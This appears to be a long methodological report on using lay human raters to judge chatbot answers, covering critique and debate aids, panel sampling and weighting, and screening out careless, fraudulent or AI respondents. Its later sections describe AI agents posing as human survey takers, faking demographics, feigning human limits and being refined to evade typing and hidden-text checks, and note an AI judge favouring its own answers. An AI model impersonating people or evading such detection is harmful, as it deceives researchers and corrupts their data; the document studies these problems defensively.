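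The rest of the study used AI raters only. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language didn't reliably help those raters. More accurate models tended to score lower on error verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. For one model, when raters had accepted a wrong maths answer before reading the justification, reading it led them to reject the answer 72% of the time before the model was trained on preferences between answers and 60% afterwards. If people react as the AI raters did, justifications could become less helpful as chatbots improve.

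### Critiques from a second model

A second model can point the rater to a particular sentence and explain what may be wrong with it. Zhu and colleagues tried a version of this in which a stronger model checked each factual claim in a justification and marked the doubtful ones. They looked at wrong answers to general-knowledge exam questions that AI raters had accepted before seeing a justification. The raters then rejected 29% of these answers when shown one model's original justifications, and 51% when shown the marked versions.

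Raters risk simply adopting the critic's verdict. In some versions of the DeepMind experiment, people saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence. When the fact-checker was right, their accuracy was as high as 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the instructions had warned them that it could be mistaken. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A safer design shows raters the disputed claim and the evidence but withholds the verdict.

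Jain and colleagues also describe earlier work on CriticGPT, a model for criticising AI output. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. If lay raters don't improve a critic's judgements, a survey team might as well use the critic alone and report that an AI made them.

### Chatbots and debates

Research on "scalable oversight" is about how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Raters in these experiments get more elaborate help, such as a chatbot they can question or two models arguing opposite sides.

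In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of AI models, and another five answered questions about 5,000-word stories they had only five minutes to read. Both groups could question an unreliable chatbot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, argued for different answers over three rounds, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine.

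Two newer experiments used topics the raters didn't know. In another part of their study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a set of experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

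| Experiment | Help | Guessing | Without help | With help | Experts or informed readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | Chatbot | 25% | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% (estimate) |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Chatbot | 25% | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% (no time limit) |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | 50% | 60% | 88% | about 89% (had the story) |
| Recchia and colleagues | Chatbot | 50% | 55% | 71% | not measured |
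| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 50% | 41.3% | 57.6% | not measured |

The debates about stories helped people without the text judge answers almost as well as readers who had it. But these judges lacked only the story, so a genuine quotation could often show them which answer was right. A lay rater judging a claim about kidney disease lacks medical training, so a genuine quotation from a medical journal may not help them decide who is right.

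The early chatbot results also had weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question and excluded the person in each group who had done far better than the rest without help. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data, they found that people did worse on questions where they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's word on the others with little questioning. They may also have talked for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

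In the newer chatbot experiment, the chatbot's help raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all of them. Participants who read arguments for both answers before the conversation did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

The gain in the newer debate experiment is statistically significant, but the participants started with many mistaken beliefs. An accuracy of 57.6% on a two-choice question is only slightly better than guessing, and with roughly 100 people in the group, the true accuracy could be no better than guessing. Having a single AI adviser argue for one answer didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Majority votes by small groups of people who had read a debate reached 62.5%, but discussing the debate in a group didn't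 improve individual accuracy. In the DeepMind experiment, a one-round debate between two AI fact-checks didn't help either.

Debate is therefore currently hard to recommend for an ordinary survey. It costs more than the other aids, and its best results come from a setting where quotations could settle the question.

### Testing whether an aid works

To test an aid, researchers can randomly assign raters from the survey's panel to judge a reference set with or without the aid. Both groups should have the same time, because raters may catch more errors just by reading more slowly.

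Overall accuracy can be misleading when judging whether an aid helps raters. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sound. Without an aid, raters accept 70% of the sound answers and reject 50% of the faulty ones, so they judge 66 answers correctly. When given a persuasive explanation, they accept 95% of the sound answers but reject only 15% of the faulty ones. They now judge 79 answers correctly, but they miss 17 of the 20 faulty ones, up from 10. A rater who accepted everything would be right about 80. The team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately and compare the aided raters with someone who always accepts the answer. If the aid is an AI's opinion, the team should also split the results by whether that opinion was right.

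Raters should also state their confidence. Comparing it with their accuracy can show whether an aid makes them surer without making them more accurate. In the exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the chatbot raised average confidence from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%. People went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, but most of the extra confidence was justified. Confidence can also help identify more reliable verdicts. After the debates about scientific developments, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

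In a long survey, the aids given to raters need a second test later on. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind study, practice raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

### Dividing the work

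Even with these aids, lay raters lack an expert's knowledge, so it makes sense to give each group the part it can judge. For example, in a survey of 300 chatbot answers about medicines, two pharmacists could write a checklist for each question. One group of lay raters would judge without help whether the answers are clear and useful, using criteria that lay users helped to write, because experts and users look for different things. A second group would use the checklists to record which required points appear in each answer. The pharmacists would check every dose, and any medical claim that the checklist doesn't cover.

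The pharmacists then audit a sample of the checklist verdicts without seeing what the lay raters decided. The sample must include answers that the lay raters passed, because rechecking only those marked as faulty would reveal false alarms but not missed faults. Sample size also matters, because if the pharmacists recheck 60 randomly chosen passed answers and find nothing wrong, up to about 5% of all passed answers could still be faulty. If they do find missed faults, they should identify which checklist items failed and judge those items themselves.

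An AI fact-checker can reduce raters' workload if its confidence is a reliable sign of whether it is right. The one in the DeepMind study judged 87.7% of sentences correctly on its own. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and sent the remaining sentences to people who saw its evidence but not its verdicts, accuracy rose to 91.3%. A survey team using this method should report which verdicts came from lay raters, which from experts and which from AI.

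## Drawing a sample of lay raters

The choice of lay raters depends on whom the survey's claim is about. "People prefer this chatbot's answers" could refer to all adults in a country, the chatbot's own users, patients with a particular disease or speakers of a particular language, and each group requires different recruiting.

Users are the easiest to sample because the company can invite a random selection from its list. Patients are harder. A survey website can ask its members whether they have lupus, but some will say yes just to earn the fee, and for a rare disease the false claims can outnumber the true ones. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 American adults in which 8% said they had served on a class of polar icebreaker that had only two ships, too few for most of those claims to be true. Recruiting through clinics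 avoids most of this problem.

For a small language, an open call may be the only practical way to recruit raters. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports on a two-week event in which about 1,680 Basque speakers cast 12,890 votes on AI answers. Most had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. Because the organisers asked about education and fluency, readers can at least see that the result is little evidence about Basque speakers who left school early or are still learning.

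### Four kinds of sample

| Kind of sample | How people get in | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Researchers pick addresses or phone numbers at random and invite the people there | Claims about a whole population |
| Opt-in panel with quotas | People sign up for paid surveys, and researchers admit a set number from each group | Broad comparisons, if the result is not close |
| Convenience sample | Researchers ask whoever is at hand, such as their students | Pilots, and claims about that group |
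| Self-selected voters | Anyone who finds the website can vote | Learning what the site's visitors like |

Even a probability sample is only partly random, because researchers know the chance that they will pick a given address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. The method is also expensive, because it relies on mailing letters to people who never asked to join. Most published surveys of AI answers therefore use opt-in panels.

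Public leaderboards don't choose their voters. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote before they learn which models they have compared, which is a strength. But *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the voting public changes over time, so a model could rise in the ranking because different people are voting. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. Like some of LMArena's visitors, they may also type short prompts just to test the models.

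### What "nationally representative" means on a panel

Survey websites offer "representative" samples, and researchers often repeat the word in their papers. On an opt-in panel, it usually means that the sample matches the census on two or three traits. PRISM, a widely used collection of ratings of AI answers by 1,500 people, is typical. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's "census-representative" samples for Britain and the United States each had 300 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity. This matching does not ensure that each sample is typical in schooling, income or time spent online.

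The pollster Gary Langer criticised the practice of calling volunteer panels "representative" at the 2026 conference of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's own advice to avoid claims of "representativeness" for such panels. AAPOR also considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them, because the usual formula assumes that participants were selected at random. A researcher can instead write "600 Prolific members, matched to American adults on age, gender and party", which lets readers judge the sample.

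### How large the errors are

There is no official count of how many Americans prefer a chatbot's answers, so researchers can't check a rating survey's results directly, but they can check whether the same kinds of sample produce accurate results on other questions. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared six samples of about 5,000 American adults each, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources, with 28 benchmarks from government data on topics such as voting, health, work and family life.

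The opt-in samples differed from the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the probability panels by 2.6. Each opt-in sample was off by more than five points on 11 to 17 benchmarks, compared with two to five for each probability panel. The gap remained after the standard remedies were applied. All three opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way.

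The average opt-in error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for each group on the probability panels. An opt-in survey's finding about what young adults think of a chatbot may therefore be much less accurate than its overall result. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who answer yes to everything, and screening can reduce this problem.

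The probability panels did worse on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. They overstated it by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote. Two of the opt-in samples were within a point of the true figure.

Pew ran one of the three probability panels, so it had an interest in the result. It also ran the surveys in 2021 and withheld the companies' names, so its averages don't measure the error of any particular website today. Mercer, who works at Pew, has since shown that careless answering was still about as common in an opt-in sample from November 2024, but that study did not repeat the comparison with probability panels.

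Mercer's results show why removing careless respondents isn't enough. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% in the sample, close to the actual election result, in which Trump won with about 50%. Removing people who failed trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and a commercial screening system put her 6 points ahead. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the careless ones had masked this because they often claimed to have voted for the winner.

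Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a company that sells both probability and opt-in surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. Pew's Courtney Kennedy partly agrees. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, she said that opt-in polls can match probability polls in measuring the views of adults as a whole on a single topic, and that badly weighted probability polls have been far off in recent elections. She still considers opt-in polls unreliable for young adults and for rare behaviour.

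### Weighting a lopsided panel

If a panel has too many young people, researchers can correct the proportions afterwards. This is called post-stratification. They work out the result separately for each group, then average the groups according to their share of the population:

weighted result = Σ (population share of group × result in group)

Suppose 1,000 raters compare an AI answer with a human one, and the AI is more popular with the young.

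| Age | Prefer the AI answer | Share of panel | Share of population | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 70% | 50% | 29% | 0.58 |
| 35–54 | 58% | 35% | 33% | 0.94 |
| 55 and over | 45% | 15% | 38% | 2.53 |

With the panel's shares, the AI wins 62% of the time (0.50 × 70 + 0.35 × 58 + 0.15 × 45). With the population's shares, it wins 57%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 raters is about 3 points, so the unweighted survey's confidence interval would have excluded the better estimate of 57%.

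The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 150 oldest raters, each of whom counts more than four times as much as a young one. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted raters that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each rater's weight. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,442, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,442, or about 690. The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.7 points. Pew Research Center (2026) limits this loss by reducing the most extreme weights, which leaves a little of the imbalance in place. A team should set quotas in advance if it can. Recruiting 290, 330 and 380 people from the three age groups gives the same 57% with the full precision of 1,000 raters.

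Quotas and weights don't help if the older people on the panel differ from older people in general. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people her age. Suppose adults over 55 in general would choose the AI answer only 35% of the time. The true figure for the whole population would then be 53%, and the weighted survey would still be 4 points too high.

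### What quotas leave unmatched

A sample can match the population on the traits used for quotas but differ considerably on others. For *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for gender, age and political party, to help decide how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. Unusually, they also published how the participants compared with the public on traits that had no quota.

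| Trait | Quota? | Sample | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | Yes | 35% | 37% |
| Republican | Yes | 27% | 25% |
| Hispanic | No | 6% | 19% |
| Middle school education or less | No | 1% | 10% |
| Master's degree, doctorate or similar | No | 17% | 13% |
| Protestant | No | 31% | 46% |
| No religion | No | 34% | 24% |
| Household income above $150,000 | No | 9% | 22% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | No | 29% | 10% |
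| More concerned than excited about AI | No | 19% | 52% |

The largest gap is in attitudes to AI, which is a problem for a survey about chatbots. Most American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but fewer than one in five participants were. People who earn money on a survey website probably like technology more than the average person does, and they may also like the way chatbots write.

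Researchers can ask raters about their attitude to AI and weight the sample to match population figures from polls. But with a sample this skewed, weighting would reduce the precision of 1,000 raters to that of about 560. Weighting also helps only if attitudes to AI affect the ratings, which is less likely when raters don't know that a machine wrote any of the answers.

In terms of Bradley and colleagues' formula, a quota lowers the correlation between taking part and preferring the AI only to the extent that the matched traits explain it. Age and party may explain very little if people both join panels and like chatbots mainly because they spend all day at a computer.

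### HUMAINE, a ranking weighted to the census

HUMAINE is the most ambitious attempt to rank chatbots with a balanced sample. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a machine-learning paper at ICLR, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific to compare 28 models. They filled 22 groups, or strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, three American political affiliations and five British parties. People could participate once for each group they belonged to.

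Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. The conversation had to last at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five questions, which covered reasoning, style, smoothness of the conversation, trust and safety, and the overall result.

The analysis gave every model a general score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. They describe these weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source. Adding up separate adjustments assumes that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or politics.

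Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many of the models below the leaders were too close to separate. The rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini did better with older people, while Mistral's Magistral Medium did better with younger people. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

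A few votes can reorder models that are nearly tied, so a shift of a few places may mean little. But chance would also affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics, and those shifted only about half as far, so the age difference is probably real. Its cause is less clear because participants chose their own topics, and older people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things.

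Ties varied even more by question. People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall result, but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge safety. The second explanation is plausible for conversations about football or cooking. Either way, the ranking on trust depends on the 35% of comparisons in which people saw a difference. Ties on the overall result were also more common among older people, at 12.5% for those aged 55 and over compared with 9.7% for those under 35.

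HUMAINE's three authors work at Prolific, which sells access to the panel they used, so they have a commercial interest in arguing against leaderboards with self-selected voters. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they have released the data so that others can repeat the analysis. But they didn't run the same comparisons with a probability sample, so HUMAINE shows that groups within Prolific differ from one another but doesn't show that a weighted Prolific sample agrees with the public. It also didn't stratify by education or income, two traits on which Konya's sample was unrepresentative.

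### How much demographics explain

Several studies suggest that balancing a sample by demographics matters less than it seems, because people of the same age, sex and ethnicity disagree so much with one another. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, then had it predict individual people's ratings. Adding age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions for people who were not in the training data. An identification number for each person who was in the data helped far more than those four traits did, so raters have stable habits that demographics don't capture.

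Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied collections of hateful and offensive comments. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself after the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. But some characteristics mattered for particular kinds of comment. In one collection, hateful words influenced older raters more than younger ones.

Ratings of AI answers show something similar, although offensiveness isn't the same as quality. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM data to predict which answers people would prefer. Personal information, which included more than demographics, raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points.

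The mix of raters still matters despite these findings, because a trait can be almost useless for predicting one person's choices and still shift an average. In the invented example above, age accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's choices across the population, yet getting the age mix wrong moved the result by more than 5 points.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few items. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight collections of safety ratings. Demographics accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters on average, and for only 2.7% in PRISM. But when they divided raters into four broad cultural groups, they found that in most of the collections roughly 10% of items would probably seem unsafe to one group and safe to the others. One was an angry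 comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from more traditional countries marked it as offensive, and none of the eight from more secular countries did. With so few raters per group, some of these splits will be due to chance, and a stricter rule lowered the share to about 3%. Still, a survey with raters from only one of the groups could not have found any of them.

It makes sense to balance a sample on traits that could plausibly affect the judgement, such as religion for answers about abortion, rather than weight it on every trait the panel records. If all three age groups in the example had preferred the AI answer 58% of the time, weighting by age would have left the result unchanged but reduced its precision as much as losing about 310 raters.

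### When a narrow sample is good enough

A narrow sample needs no correction when the claim is equally narrow. A university that wants to know whether its first-year students find a chatbot's explanations clear should ask them. Convenience samples are also fine for finding confusing instructions in a pilot or showing that something can happen, as the study of three psychiatrists did.

How well an opt-in panel supports a claim about all adults depends partly on the size of the lead. Pew's average opt-in error of about 6 points is a rough guide, though it comes from questions about facts of people's lives rather than ratings. On a decent opt-in panel, sampling problems could easily account for a 54% preference for one chatbot but would be unlikely to account for an 80% preference.

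Looking at each group separately also helps. Konya and colleagues asked their participants to vote on sets of goals for chatbots, such as leading users to a better understanding of their condition. Between 96% and 98% supported each full set. When the researchers split the participants by age, education, religion, income, feelings about AI and several other traits, support was at least 92% in every group. Reweighting those groups could not bring total support below 92%, so the skews in the table hardly matter for this result. The remaining risk is that Protestants or AI sceptics on Prolific differ from those who would never join.

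### Why a representative sample can't supply expertise

Konya and colleagues give the example of Alice, a member of the public who is rating a chatbot's replies to someone in a medical emergency. She wants the person to survive, but without medical training she may prefer the wrong reply. She is entitled to her values, but her rating also depends on a prediction about which reply will help, and that prediction can be mistaken. If most adults would make the same mistake, a representative sample will make it at the same rate.

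Members of the public and mental health experts answered different questions. For each of three kinds of conversation about mental health, the public proposed the outcomes they wanted and the ones they feared. Seven experts tidied the wording, and a second public sample voted on the edited proposals. The experts then wrote rules they expected to bring about the desired outcomes, such as never telling users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms.

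A rating survey can divide the work in the same way. A representative sample of adults could say whether an answer about insomnia should mainly reassure people, help them sleep tonight or send them to a doctor. Sleep specialists would then judge which chatbot answer is most likely to do that.

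## Checking that raters are human, attentive and unaided

Even a well-drawn sample doesn't guarantee that the people selected will read and judge the answers themselves. Raters may click without reading, run several accounts, ask a chatbot which answer is better, or have an AI agent (software that can operate a web browser by itself) complete the whole survey. Each problem needs its own checks, and every check also excludes some honest people.

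| Problem | Checks that help | What gets past them | Who may be wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless people | Questions with an obvious right answer, minimum times | People who read only the checks | Fast readers, people still learning the language |
| False identities | Government ID with a selfie, checks for shared devices and locations | Stolen or compromised accounts | Housemates on one connection, people unwilling to show ID |
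| People who consult a chatbot | Records of copying, pasting and typing | Screenshots, a second device | People who draft in another program |
| Agents that do the whole survey | Typing patterns, instructions that only software can see | Software built to evade those particular tests | People whose screen readers read hidden text aloud |

### Careless people and false identities

The usual attention check is an instruction to choose a particular option, such as "Select 'disagree' for this line". *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* (2021) reviews earlier work in which people who failed such checks were more likely to rush through the survey. Failing a check is therefore reasonable evidence of carelessness. A practised survey-taker can spot the check and skim everything else, so passing is weaker evidence of care.

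A rating survey can check attention with an item that resembles the real task, such as a question about a rash where one of the two answers is about car insurance. Anyone who reads both answers will choose correctly. Researchers shouldn't use the genuine items to screen raters, because removing those who often disagree with the majority will make agreement look higher than it is.

Minimum times screen out people who could not have read the answers, but not chatbot users. In an experiment described below, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

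One person with many accounts can pass every attention check on all of them. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) warns that fraudsters can use AI to pose as many valid respondents. If one person completes the same survey 30 times, the analysis will treat one opinion as 30 independent ones. CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey participants, requires government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect panel, but concedes that stolen identities or compromised accounts could get through. An ID check also can't guarantee that the person who passed it is the one who completes the survey.

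Researchers sometimes mistake careless people for bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed all but 3% of its questionnaire responses to bots. More recent papers dispute this and attribute most of the poor responses to people. The distinction matters because a test that blocks bots doesn't screen out inattentive people.

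### What Westwood's software shows about attention checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, November 2025), Westwood tested how well an AI program could pass for a survey participant. The program used OpenAI's o4-mini. For each trial, it received an invented age, education, income and political party, and it stored its earlier answers to stay consistent.

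Westwood gave the AI program 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that are easy for AI but that most people can't do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of them, because its instructions were to imitate human limits.

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a respondent is human, though the checks still catch careless people. Making the checks harder is a poor response, since Westwood warns that difficult tests tend to exclude people with less education and people whose first language isn't English. Their views may matter most in a survey about whether AI answers are clear.

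The experiment didn't test whether the program could join a real panel. To save time, Westwood also collected the answers without the part of the program that moves a mouse and types like a person, so the 99.8% doesn't include checks on typing.

### Capability is not prevalence

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that software that can complete a survey isn't necessarily taking part in any. An agent on Prolific would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid patterns that reveal many accounts are under common control. Westwood's experiment tested neither requirement. He doesn't claim that such software dominates survey panels, but he argues that even a small number of artificial respondents could cause meaningful errors.

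Rothschild and colleagues submitted the reply to PNAS on 27 February 2026. The journal rejected it on 22 May, and they then posted it online unchanged. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Their main argument doesn't depend on trusting them, since anyone can check what Westwood tested. Their complaint that he withheld his code is weaker, because he states in his manuscript that the code for generating and analysing the responses is public and that he held back only the scripts for submitting them to a survey website.

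### Two attempts to count the agents

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) made one of the two main attempts to measure how common AI agents are among survey respondents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, they recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their main test, an automated check for signs that an agent was operating the survey, flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents.

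Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys that the team had AI agents complete and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The validation was also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 3%, so a platform where the detector flagged 1% might have had no agents. The detector could also have missed agents unlike the five in the validation.

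Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Seven tests were of little use because hardly any agents failed them or more than 16% of the people did. The other five covered typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth, two instructions in transparent text that only software would notice, and reCAPTCHA, a Google tool for spotting bots. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of these five as potential AI.

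| Source | Responses | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

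These rates are far higher than Gordon and colleagues' 1%, but the two studies counted different things. The typing test flags suspicious pasting and too few keystrokes, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can fail it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may come from people who broke the rules by looking things up or pasting text. Gordon and colleagues treated people who used chatbots for help as a separate problem from agents.

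Counting everyone who fails at least one test also raises the total, because each extra test is another chance for an honest person to fail. On Prolific, 1.5% failed the typing test, but 6.0% failed at least one of the five tests.

The 2.4% from the in-person group is probably too low a baseline for people at home. Research assistants ran those sessions, so participants had little chance to paste in answers. The researchers also chose the five tests partly because these same 211 people rarely failed them.

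Recruitment and sample size may explain more of the gap. Gordon and colleagues recruited participants with high approval ratings from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues had only 76 to 205 responses per platform, so Prolific's 6.0% has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10% and doesn't differ significantly from the in-person rate.

Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk, and neither found good evidence of many agents on Prolific. Failure rates of 14% or 20% on the platforms in between are harder to interpret because they could reflect agents, pasted chatbot answers or ordinary rule-breaking. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures will increasingly matter for judging older studies rather than planning new ones.

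A determined programmer can still build an agent that passes the tests. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all the tests to do this, and after repeated refinement the agent never failed the four it attempted. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee. Westwood put the cost of his much simpler program at about five cents a survey. Researchers can keep evasion expensive by varying their tests and not announcing them in advance.

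### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who can't decide between two answers about tax law might paste both into ChatGPT and copy its choice. The survey would then record an AI's judgement as a person's. This is especially damaging when the survey is about chatbots, because an AI judge may favour its own answers, as Feng and colleagues found with GPT-5.5.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people to answer a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted to using AI, who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, or who pasted as many times as there were written questions. By these signs, 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk had used a chatbot. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, so a high approval rating doesn't guarantee unaided work.

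Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a chatbot. Their method could wrongly flag someone who wrote answers in a word processor, and could miss someone who gave a chatbot screenshots and used it for only a few answers. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate there could be from about 3% to 19%. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure with a larger sample. They compared keystrokes with submitted text for 928 Prolific participants in the same summer and concluded that about 9% had probably used AI or had someone else write their answers.

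A looser definition of suspicious behaviour gives a much higher rate. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. That figure includes anyone who copied an unfamiliar word to look it up.

How often people use a language model also depends on the task. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated that about a third had used one (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Chatbots summarise well, so this rate is weak evidence about surveys in which people mostly click.

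Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of 712,930 submissions, although 68% of the people had used it for at least one. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

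The 1% leaves out help from other chatbots, which three quarters of the group used more than once a month, but including people who never use ChatGPT would have lowered the average. The figure also covers every kind of study on Prolific. A survey that asks lay people to compare long technical answers may tempt them to seek help more than most studies do. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks.

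About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. A rater who copies an item into a chatbot and then clicks "Answer B" doesn't paste anything into the survey. A rating survey should therefore record copying as well as pasting, and ask for a typed reason after a few items.

Written reasons are limited evidence that a rater is human and unaided. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds that detectors can recognise answers written entirely by AI, but do little better than chance when an agent completes a whole survey in an assigned character. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Typing records can reveal agents whose words look human,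 which may be why Zhang and colleagues had more success.

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the number of flagged people on Prolific fell from four in 50 to none, though this could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on agents. In February 2026, Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts and the version that asked for human answers in none of 30. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7, and Gemini's agent refused every time.

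Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk it probably reduced chatbot use, but 29% of participants then gave useless responses, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

If a survey gives raters an AI aid on purpose, the instructions should say exactly which help is allowed.

### How bad responses move the result

The effect of bad responses depends on how many there are and which answer they favour:

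survey result = (1 − c) × true preference + c × preference among bad responses

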